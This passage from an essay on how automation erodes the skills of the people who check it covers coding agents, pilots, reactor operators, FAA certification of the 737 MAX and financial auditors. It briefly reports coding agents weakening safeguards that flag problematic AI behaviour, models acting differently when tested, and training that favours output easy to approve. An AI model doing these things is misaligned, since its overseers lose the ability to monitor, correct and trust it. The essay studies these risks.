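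Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A US tax change that year also made companies spread the deduction for software development costs over several years. Either could have led firms to stop hiring young programmers. The economists addressed this by comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that hits the whole firm equally. They found similar results when they left out technology companies and computer jobs.

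That second check strengthens the case that AI affected young workers in general. It is weaker evidence about software, because higher interest rates and the tax change could have hit developers harder than other staff at the same firm. AI alone also does not easily explain the timing, because the decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and no agent could do a junior programmer's job. The Budget Lab at Yale, using government survey data, found no discernible disruption to the overall mix of occupations by autumn 2025, but such surveys include few young programmers and could easily miss a change confined to them.

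Seniority may protect employees more than it protects freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers lost at least as much work to generative AI as other freelancers did. An employee's knowledge of the company's systems may explain the difference, since a client who wants one small program has little use for that kind of knowledge.

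Fewer junior jobs today could mean fewer technical auditors in ten years, but one doesn't necessarily lead to the other, because a company could hire half as many beginners and teach them better.

### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

Rules on AI often require a person to supervise an automated system and step in if it goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They start from Bainbridge's account of plant operators.

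They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue, so people start to approve without looking closely. They also argue that developers lose practice when they stop writing code, and that newcomers may never get any.

The last part of the argument is that an AI system may change in ways that make its reviewers' inattention more likely, whereas the chemical plant run by Bainbridge's operators stayed the same when they stopped paying attention. Developers train AI models partly on people's reactions to them. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and smooth plans, and the developer counts approval as success, training will favor output that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

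Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers had adopted shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. They also felt distant from code they had not written, which made even simple faults harder to find and fix. Experts relied on the agent too much when they worked slightly outside their field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

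Unit tests are a sensible shortcut for reviewing an agent's code if somebody other than the agent wrote them. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to write code that processes European invoices, and the code reads 03/04 as March 4 instead of April 3. If the agent also writes the tests, they will expect March 4 and pass. A reviewer who checks only that the tests pass would miss the mistake, though someone who knows European invoices would catch it quickly.

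Interviews can show that developers take shortcuts, but not how many faults they miss as a result. Much of the other evidence is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from developers and a study of brain activity during essay writing. They also cite *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), which followed the introduction of AI that plans radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster, but after some months specialists said that their intuition was "rusting" and that they approved plans too quickly. The study lasted a year and involved 42 staff, which is long and large for research of this kind. But its methods were qualitative, so it didn't measure how much worse anyone would plan without the software.

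One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, whereas an agent takes actions and needs someone to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The first answer is persuasive for a developer who supervises agents live, but it applies less to an auditor, who can pause, read the logs afterwards and run the program again.

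Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit auditors too. A company can plant errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, require staff to do some work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from a change from approving it. An outside auditor could ask for the results of the planted errors, or plant some independently, and learn more than from a written policy requiring human review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the same records could also be used to monitor employees' performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without paying more attention.

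### Whether checking raises the skill required

Others argue that programmers are moving to more skilled work, as they did after Kraft wrote. When a machine writes the code, an engineer has more time to decide what to build, design tests and review results, all of which take more judgment than typing. Rajpal partly agrees, noting that finding a bug in plausible-looking code can take a more senior engineer than writing the function from scratch.

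But Rajpal doubts that clients will pay for it. He compares programming with translation, where many translators moved from writing texts to correcting machine drafts. Clients paid less for corrections than for original translation, even though correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch. He says freelancers now report the same with AI-generated work. Babbage expected employers to pay for each step according to the skill it requires, but these clients seem to underestimate the skill. Rajpal also expects AI to take over the checking in turn. His position paper draws on unfinished interviews, and salaried engineers at AI companies are in a far stronger position than the freelancers he describes.

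Some of the checking is already automatic. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. After a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain, because excellent engineers had missed those bugs, but by the same estimate the reviewer would have missed about two-thirds. A model that reviews code from a similar model may also share its misunderstandings. Agents can also damage the checks. EconoTimes reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

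Better tests and formal proof can check code without somebody reading every line. In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule that should always hold, such as that compressing a file and decompressing it returns the original, and software tries thousands of inputs, looking for one that violates the rule. For a formal proof, someone writes down mathematically what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that it does so for every possible input. The checker is a small program that an outsider can run without trusting whoever wrote the code or the proof. This is a large advantage for independent auditing over review by the developer's staff.

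The judgment then lies in stating what to prove. If a sorting program is required only to produce output that is in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The author should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker would not have detected the omission. This omission is easy to see, but nobody has a complete mathematical statement to prove for much of what an AI auditor wants to know, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

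Easier testing also doesn't guarantee that people test well. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, a software engineer who blogs as danluu writes that software quality seems to be getting worse, even though agents make it easier than ever to reach a given standard through good testing. This is one engineer's impression, but if it is right, the scarce skill is knowing which tests to ask for, which people have usually learned by writing programs that failed.

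### Security flaws found and fixed

Computer security offers a rare measurement of how far checking and repair can fall behind. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in widely used software, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them.

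Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (reported in Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix.

A shortage of skilled reviewers could produce such a gap. Before changing anything, a maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, understand why the code was written that way, and find a repair that doesn't break something else. Few people know a given program well enough to do this, and finding flaws faster doesn't increase the number of people who can.

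But the figure could have other explanations. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs, so they may have the skill but not the time. Some reports will be duplicates or describe flaws that are hard to exploit, which maintainers can sensibly leave until later. Companies test and release updates on a schedule, and people who find flaws often keep the details private until a fix is ready. Maintainers may also have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open. Since the count is a snapshot, a report from the previous week counts the same as one that has waited for months.

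A ledger would help separate these causes if it recorded when a maintainer received each report, confirmed it, wrote a fix and released it. A long wait before confirmation would suggest that too few people can judge reports, or that those people have too little time. A long wait between the fix and its release would point to testing and scheduling. To separate skill from time, someone could pay a group of maintainers to work on the backlog full-time, and if it barely shrank, money alone would not be enough to clear it.

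Mathematicians face a smaller version of the same problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a batch of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. These corrections are public, as is the ledger of security flaws. But most of the code that agents write inside AI companies is private, so outsiders can't count the faults in it that haven't been found or fixed.

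## Pilot skills and aircraft certification

Aviation's record is far more public than that of the AI companies. Governments license pilots, set minimum amounts of practice, and publish what investigators find after a crash. Airlines also automated early, so pilots now spend most of a flight supervising the systems that fly the aircraft, but they still have to take over when those systems fail. Bainbridge described the same irony in chemical plants. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, have a different problem, because they must judge aircraft designed by a manufacturer's much larger staff.

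### Which flying skills fade

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates and displays the control movements the aircraft needs. A flight management computer stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. Pilots can turn these off separately, so researchers can test one skill at a time.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, they flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A second pilot carried out their instructions but offered no advice.

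The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact. During the arrival, pilots flying without the autopilot or flight director strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 7 times out of 48, compared with 4 out of 48 under full automation, which is not a significant difference. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both systems off. Partial automation caused more trouble when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 with the flight director on and only twice without it. Eleven of the 16 practiced with the flight director on, but Casner and colleagues think this practice is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp.

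The pilots did much worse at navigation when the researchers took away the flight management computer and had them use radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practiced. Nearly all tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten the procedure. But only one pilot finished without an error. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it, and three went below the minimum safe altitude on the approach.

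The researchers also planted three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have announced them, so they could test whether pilots noticed a problem and whether they could diagnose it. When one of the compass displays began to drift, 15 of the 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only nine diagnosed the fault, and six followed the faulty display off course. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots relied on the readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, while the others set it off 4 to 13 times. Pilots who said they practiced puzzling faults in their airline's training did no better, possibly because that training covers a few familiar failures.

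About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their navigation skills. The study had only 16 volunteers, and the correlation could also mean that weaker navigators are less attentive in general. Nobody had tested these pilots before they used automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

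A larger study found that hand-flying skill fades too. For *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without a flight director, and measured how far they strayed from the radio beam that leads to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. This doesn't necessarily contradict Casner's result, because Casner counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while average deviation also includes smaller ones. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that long experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

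Both studies tested people who had first learned to fly by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if airlines train future pilots differently, since pilots can't retain a skill they never mastered.

### Three landings in 90 days

*Pilot qualification*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. Pilots can do all of these in a simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls this a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

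This practice requirement prevents a complete lapse, but it covers only a few minutes at each end of a flight. Casner's pilots presumably met it, since they were active airline pilots who had averaged 623 hours in the previous year, but fifteen of them still made mistakes in navigation.

In January 2013 the FAA issued voluntary guidance to cover the rest of the flight. An analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to emphasize hand flying in training.

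In 2014 and 2015 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, visited nine randomly selected airlines to see what had come of this. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot, which shows that such analysis was possible. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which resembles the FAA's advice, but its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments.

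Asking pilots about their skills is not a reliable alternative. The inspector general cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 depending on the maneuver, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. Official tests can also miss weak manual flying. One pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during an evaluation, to avoid mistakes.

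More hand flying on passenger flights would have drawbacks. Automation has made flying safer and more precise, and airlines have to use the autopilot at high altitudes, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above one another. Pilots can practice in simulators without these drawbacks. By 2019 airlines had to train pilots to fly arrivals and departures manually, recover from stalls, and handle the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the fault that had brought nearly all of Casner's pilots close to a stall. FAA (2022), a later safety alert on the subject, cites Casner's study. Simulator sessions don't measure how often pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

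### The stricter rule for reactor operators

People who operate American nuclear reactors work under a much more demanding practice requirement, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* section sets out.

| | Airline pilots | Operators of power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter |
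| Return after a lapse | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot | 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator, including a complete tour of the plant |
| Tests | Proficiency checks, in which pilots may use some automation | An operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years |
| Faults to practice | Stalls, unreliable airspeed and other abnormal events | Loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater every year; failed instruments and faulty automatic controls every two years |

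The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the operators, must approve each plant's training program. The company running the plant normally gives the tests and certifies the results. The commission can ask for copies or examine the operators itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's word that its staff are competent.

Much of this is easier for a reactor than for an airline. Each license covers a single plant, so the company can train its operators on a simulator with the same controls. Minimum hours are a crude measure, because an operator could meet them by spending seven quiet shifts watching a plant that runs automatically. The annual test and the simulated faults do more to address Bainbridge's concern, but her warning about unknown faults still applies.

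Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that such rules count practice and test proficiency at fixed intervals. They would instead start from which errors people must be able to catch unaided and how long they might have to manage before help arrives. None of the evidence they review shows how much a given change in practice affects later performance, so nobody can yet say whether seven shifts is the right number.

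### Boeing engineers acting for the FAA

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety regulations. The agency has never done all this work with its own staff. According to Department of Transportation testimony to Congress, the government has used private designees, who act on its behalf, since the 1920s. Congress has repeatedly expanded the practice, and in 2018 it directed the FAA to delegate more.

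At a large manufacturer, the designee is a unit inside the company, under an FAA Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has had one since 2009, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that reviewed it. Boeing pays the unit's members, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply.

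Boeing's unit was far larger than the FAA office that oversaw it. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the unit had 1,500 employees and the office had 47. Of those 47, 25 were engineers or technical project managers, one for every 60 employees in Boeing's unit. FlightGlobal reports that the office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program. The FAA also had test pilots and specialists elsewhere, so these figures somewhat understate the expertise it could call on.

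### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an old design. Boeing added flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It did so repeatedly before two fatal crashes, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019.

Boeing first intended MCAS for an extreme flight condition, then extended it to lower speeds in normal flight. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing did not point out this change to the FAA's certification engineers. Soon afterwards the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official who approved the removal told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change. However, FAA pilots in a different office, who were test-flying the aircraft in 2016, knew about it.

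The certification process also let Boeing influence what the FAA examined, because the agency relied on the company to identify significant changes from earlier models. Gates reports that Boeing did not list MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* were in a similar position when they had to find gaps in a search their opponent had run.

FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash and almost 20 months after the aircraft entered service. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing that conclusion when the second aircraft crashed.

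Other investigators put more weight on expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel found that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. AIN (2019) reports that the panel recommended a review of whether the FAA's Boeing office had enough experienced specialists. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Bulletin as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, found that staff turnover had left two relatively inexperienced FAA engineers overseeing the early work on MCAS.

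Missing information and missing expertise are hard to separate here. A better engineer could not have deduced the facts that Boeing left out of the assessment. But someone who had worked on similar systems might have noticed that it did not cover what happens if the software activates several times, and refused to approve it until Boeing explained this. The radiologist who thought to ask about chest drains had the same kind of knowledge.

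The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so a check for compliance alone would have found little. The OIG also found that the process did not make Boeing's unit independent enough. Gates describes documented cases in which Boeing managers had pressed the unit to approve work without enough time to review it.

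### Why the FAA delegates

In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that doing all certification in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Aviation Today (2019) reports that he also defended delegating work to manufacturers, saying that when the FAA identified hazards jointly with them, it learned things it would not otherwise find out. He added that the European regulator delegates even more. A manufacturer usually knows the most about its own aircraft, and Insurance Journal (2019) gives manufacturers' broader expertise as one reason regulators around the world use similar arrangements.

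Elwell was defending his agency, and his estimate is for the most expensive alternative. The FAA could also review the riskiest systems itself and delegate the rest. That was roughly the original aim, since delegating routine work was supposed to free the agency's specialists for the most important safety questions. For that to work, the agency has to know enough about a new design to recognize those questions, and with MCAS it let Boeing decide what they were. According to FlightGlobal, the joint review avoided a broad judgment on delegation itself. The MAX is strong evidence against delegating to a company that also decides what the regulator looks at, but it doesn't show that a government could do without the company's engineers.

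### Reforms since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which ordered changes in certification and more staff for the FAA division that oversees Boeing. A year later a Senate Commerce Committee report collected accounts from seven named whistleblowers at the FAA and in industry. According to AirInsight's summary, the report describes the FAA as often understaffed and at times unable to certify complex systems. The whistleblowers chose to come forward, so they are not a representative sample, but they had direct experience of the work.

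The law also set up the expert panel on Boeing's delegated unit. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had left fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them, though Boeing could still retaliate through their pay and furlough ranking. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024. Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

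The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, which the FAA said it would complete by 2025, according to Airfreight News. Two were still open in June 2026, and both concern weaknesses that the MAX exposed. One is to update the FAA's rule on changed products so that it deals properly with new technology in older designs. The other is to introduce written procedures and better records in the group that helps determine what pilots need to know about a new aircraft.

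Progress on factory inspection has also been limited. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024) judged those processes ineffective. That audit concerned how Boeing builds the 737 and 787 rather than how the FAA approves a design, so it isn't evidence that certification has failed to improve. But closing 12 of 14 recommendations doesn't show that the agency's engineers would now understand a system like MCAS in time.

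### Practicing a task and judging a new design

Pilots and reactor operators repeat a task that changes slowly. A regulator can describe the task, simulate it, and count how often each person does it. Employers also have a reason to pay for practice, since they can't legally run a flight or a reactor without qualified people.

An FAA engineer may next have to review a system that nobody has certified before and that its builders understand best. Requiring the engineer to review a certain number of designs each quarter would keep them in practice at reading safety assessments, but it would not supply facts that the manufacturer left out. The FAA needs a right to that information and a manufacturer that reports every change. The inspector general recommended new procedures for such reports.

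Delegation may also take away the work that a regulator's engineers learn from. If Boeing's unit handles the routine approvals, a new FAA engineer has fewer simple cases to practice on before meeting a difficult one. This is an inference, but it fits the account of two inexperienced engineers overseeing MCAS. The FAA could reserve some routine approvals for its own junior staff, though this would slow certification. It could also give them old safety assessments with known omissions, including the one for MCAS, and see who asks for the missing information.

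Even a practice requirement for pilots depends on examiners who can judge the result. In interviews for the inspector general's 2016 report, FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess how well a pilot monitors the aircraft, beyond listening for the call-outs that pilots make when they notice or change something. Those inspectors would have had trouble telling whether an airline's pilots had practiced monitoring a great deal or not at all.

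## Financial auditing and its junior staff

Financial auditors check accounts that other people have prepared and sign an opinion on whether they give a fair picture of the company. The profession is the nearest existing model for independent audits of AI, and it is now automating the junior work through which its members learned to judge.

### How checking became a profession

If audits were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to order one. Britain made an annual audit compulsory for companies in 1900, and American laws of 1933 and 1934 required audited accounts from companies that sell securities to the public.

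Governments also restricted who could do the work. New York passed the first American law licensing certified public accountants in 1896, and candidates today must pass exams and work under supervision. The exams are meant to test what people can do unaided. City AM reported in December 2025 that the accountancy body ACCA would stop nearly all remote exams because so many students were cheating with AI.

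Trainee auditors learn by doing the dull parts of an audit. They count stock in warehouses, compare the cash in the books with what the bank confirms, and trace recorded sales to invoices and delivery notes. If a company records a $2 million sale on December 30 and a trainee finds that the goods left the warehouse on January 4, the recorded date could be a mistake. But five such sales, all approved by the same manager, suggest that somebody is inflating the year's profit. A trainee who has traced hundreds of ordinary sales knows what the paperwork should look like and is more likely to notice these discrepancies.

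Auditors can be sued for bad work, within limits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought newly issued securities can sue the auditor over false accounts, and the auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably to avoid liability. But in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for mere negligence, because a careless auditor could then owe unlimited sums to strangers.

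For a long time, large American audit firms reviewed each other, and nobody outside the profession routinely inspected them. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and issued a favorable report weeks after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company in Houston, used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December.

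Enron paid Andersen $52 million for the year 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. One of them noted after the meeting that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

Carl Bass, a partner in the Arthur Andersen group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting, objected to some of the transactions of Enron, an Andersen audit client. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. More expertise would not have helped while the partners who depended on Enron as a client could overrule the firm's experts.

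Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then only four of the five largest audit firms remained. Regulators have worried about losing another ever since. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has rehearsed the failure of a large firm with the Bank of England and others, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*.

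Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Often management, in practice | A committee of independent directors |
| Consulting for audit clients | Mostly allowed | Largely banned, including bookkeeping and designing financial systems; tax advice needs the committee's approval |
| Longest term for a lead partner | Seven years, under the profession's own rules | Five years |
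| Who inspects the large firms | Other audit firms | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), every year |

The PCAOB examines parts of selected audits and each firm's quality controls. Congress funded it through a levy on listed companies and, later, brokers, so its inspectors don't depend on the audit firms for money. But audited companies still pay their auditors, and the $25 million Enron paid for its audit would be legal today.

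PCAOB staff were still describing independence problems in September 2024, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Board Agenda (2026) reports that FRC inspectors raised ethics and independence issues in audits by PwC and EY, in the same year that the British government called off further audit reform. Since 2020 the four largest firms in Britain have agreed to run their audit practices separately from their other businesses, and the FRC considers all four materially compliant. Auditors who follow every rule on fees can still be too deferential to management. The FRC's review describes a general failure to challenge management's assumptions enough, particularly on revenue and asset values.

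### Junior work moves offshore and into software

Audit firms started sending routine work to shared service centers, many of them in India, more than a decade ago. The PCAOB's *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024) covers six large American firms. One wanted the centers to do about 20% of its audit hours, and at another the centers did about 6% in 2023, after growing by 28% in a year. The interviews included 15 practice leaders and 141 partners, according to Going Concern's *Firms Tell the PCAOB There’s an Offshoring Brain Drain*. One interviewee complained: "Our staff now will never see cash testing, as it is done offshore." That person expected the damage to appear when those staff became managers and had to review work they had never done.

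Interviewees at three firms said the centers improved quality by doing routine tests the same way every time, and PCAOB staff observed fewer deficiencies at firms with more centralized procedures. But deficiency rates were also lowest at the firms where the largest share of interviewees had spent their whole careers, which gives some support to the old apprenticeship. With only six firms, both patterns could be coincidence.

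Offshoring also shifts the apprenticeship to staff in offshore centers, who learn tasks such as testing cash. The Accountant reports that about a quarter of KPMG's UK audit staff work offshore, and the FRC found that remote teams increasingly exercise professional judgment, sometimes on complex matters. Those teams could produce the next generation of experts if the firms promote their members.

Junior auditors don't get practice at testing when software does it. Audit tools can now examine every entry in a ledger instead of a sample and score each one for how unusual it looks. The FRC says such scoring is increasingly common, as is software that matches transactions to supporting evidence. If a tool flags 40 entries out of three million, the trainee studies those 40 without having seen many ordinary ones.

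The firms describe faster change than the regulator has seen. The journalist Alkan reports in ACCA's magazine that EY gave AI agents some of its audit work in April 2026 and expects them to support every stage of an audit by 2028. FRC inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI over the past year, but they inspect finished audits, so their findings lag behind current practice.

Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that AI is used first for the tasks that used to train juniors, such as reconciliations and document review. Juniors will increasingly evaluate AI's findings instead. Public Accountant's *Embracing the AI frontier* summarizes a June 2025 meeting of regulators, educators and auditors, one of whom feared that juniors would accept AI output without question unless firms trained them to challenge it. Steve Neal, head of audit at Shaw Gibbs,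 says in ICAEW's *Is the world really running out of auditors?* (2026) that AI will do some of the laborious work and make the early years of the job more interesting.

Audits can get better while the training of junior auditors gets worse. *PCAOB Reports on Integration of GenAI in Audits & Financial Reporting* (2024) mentions a study in which AI improved audit quality and displaced junior auditors. The experienced people reviewing the AI's work had learned auditing before AI was introduced.

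### Fewer graduates and a disputed shortage

PwC planned to cut entry-level audit hiring in the United States by 39%, from 1,676 people in the year to June 2025 to 1,015 in 2028. SightsIn Plus (2025) takes the figures from a leaked presentation, which listed technology, offshoring and low staff turnover as reasons. PwC confirmed that it was lowering its campus hiring targets, according to Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring*.

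In Britain, TechFinitive's *AI hits jobs for consultants, graduates* reports that graduate recruitment fell by 29% at KPMG and 18% at Deloitte, while PwC took 200 fewer graduates. These figures cover whole firms, not only audit. AI is probably a minor cause so far, since PwC's UK chief mainly blamed weak productivity (Fortune, 2025). ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, surveyed mid-sized firms and found that 40% expected to take fewer graduate trainees but 49% expected more school leavers. The firms cited payroll taxes, apprenticeship funding and employment law. Some of the training may simply be starting at 18 instead of after university.

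Some of the profession's leaders say it is running out of auditors. Pascal Jauffret, who runs the international firm Forvis Mazars, argues that demand for large audits is growing while fewer firms can do them. Hilde Blomme of Accountancy Europe adds that in some countries more auditors are retiring than joining. The people the PCAOB interviewed blamed better pay in finance and the 150 hours of college credit that an American license has usually required, which in practice means a fifth year of study.

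PwC planned to cut about 175 junior auditors in Britain in 2025 because so few were leaving voluntarily, according to Bloomberg's *PwC Plans Cuts, Lower Pay Rises on Tougher Market Conditions* (2025). A profession short of people would not normally cut its junior staff. The number of capable firms is not obviously shrinking either. FRC data show that firms outside the largest four raised their share of audits of listed companies, banks and insurers from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024. But they did less well on quality. Only half of the audits that the FRC inspected outside its group of largest firms needed no more than limited improvements.

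The shortage may be real, but only among experienced staff. The FRC's latest figures show high turnover in that group and continued workload pressure. The New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2025) describes managers and partners doing junior tasks themselves, which leaves nobody to review the work. Hiring fewer beginners now would worsen the shortage of experienced staff in the 2030s, unless software also reduces the need for managers.

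### What the regulator knows about the firms' AI tools

The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (June 2025) reviewed how Britain's six largest audit firms approve software for use in audits. All six tested tools before releasing them, but none formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse. When firms monitored a tool, they mostly counted its users for licensing purposes. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form. The evidence covers ordinary data analysis as well as AI, and it dates from 2024, so the firms may have improved since.

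The effect is hard to measure because no test can confirm an audit's findings the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, and many of the errors that auditors miss never come to light. A firm could plant known errors in a copy of a client's ledger and compare teams that use the tool with teams that don't. The results from the teams without the tool would also show how well the firm's staff can audit unaided.

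In March 2026, the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which it described in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance says reviewers must be competent to spot faults in AI output, and it warns about automation bias. But it says only that monitoring after release "may provide valuable information". It also names the erosion of human expertise as a risk but does not address it, because the guidance covers only the quality of individual audits.

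One of the worked examples from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) resembles Braverman's separation of conception from execution. An AI tool summarizes the minutes of a client's board meetings, following prompts written in advance that specify which matters may be relevant. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can ask a central technical team whether the change is appropriate. The FRC's reason for this arrangement is that specialists can write and test better prompts. The auditor still assesses the risks, but whoever wrote the prompts has already decided much of what to look for.

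In July 2026 the FRC announced a review of how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI in audits. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) summarizes the regulator's November guidance on a newer threat to independence. Auditors' software can produce findings useful to the client's managers. An auditor who passes them on may end up advising the people whose decisions the auditor has to check, especially if the analysis was not part of the audit.

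American regulators seem to be further behind. In the PCAOB's *Leading with Clarity* (2025), a board member asked whether the regulator would lead the change or "continue to lag behind it".

### Auditing a client's AI

Using AI to audit accounts is a different job from auditing the AI that a client uses. If a bank uses a model to estimate how many of its loans will go unpaid, its financial auditor has to decide whether the resulting figure in the accounts is reasonable. Someone auditing the model would also check whether it is fair to applicants, who can change it, and how it performs in a recession.

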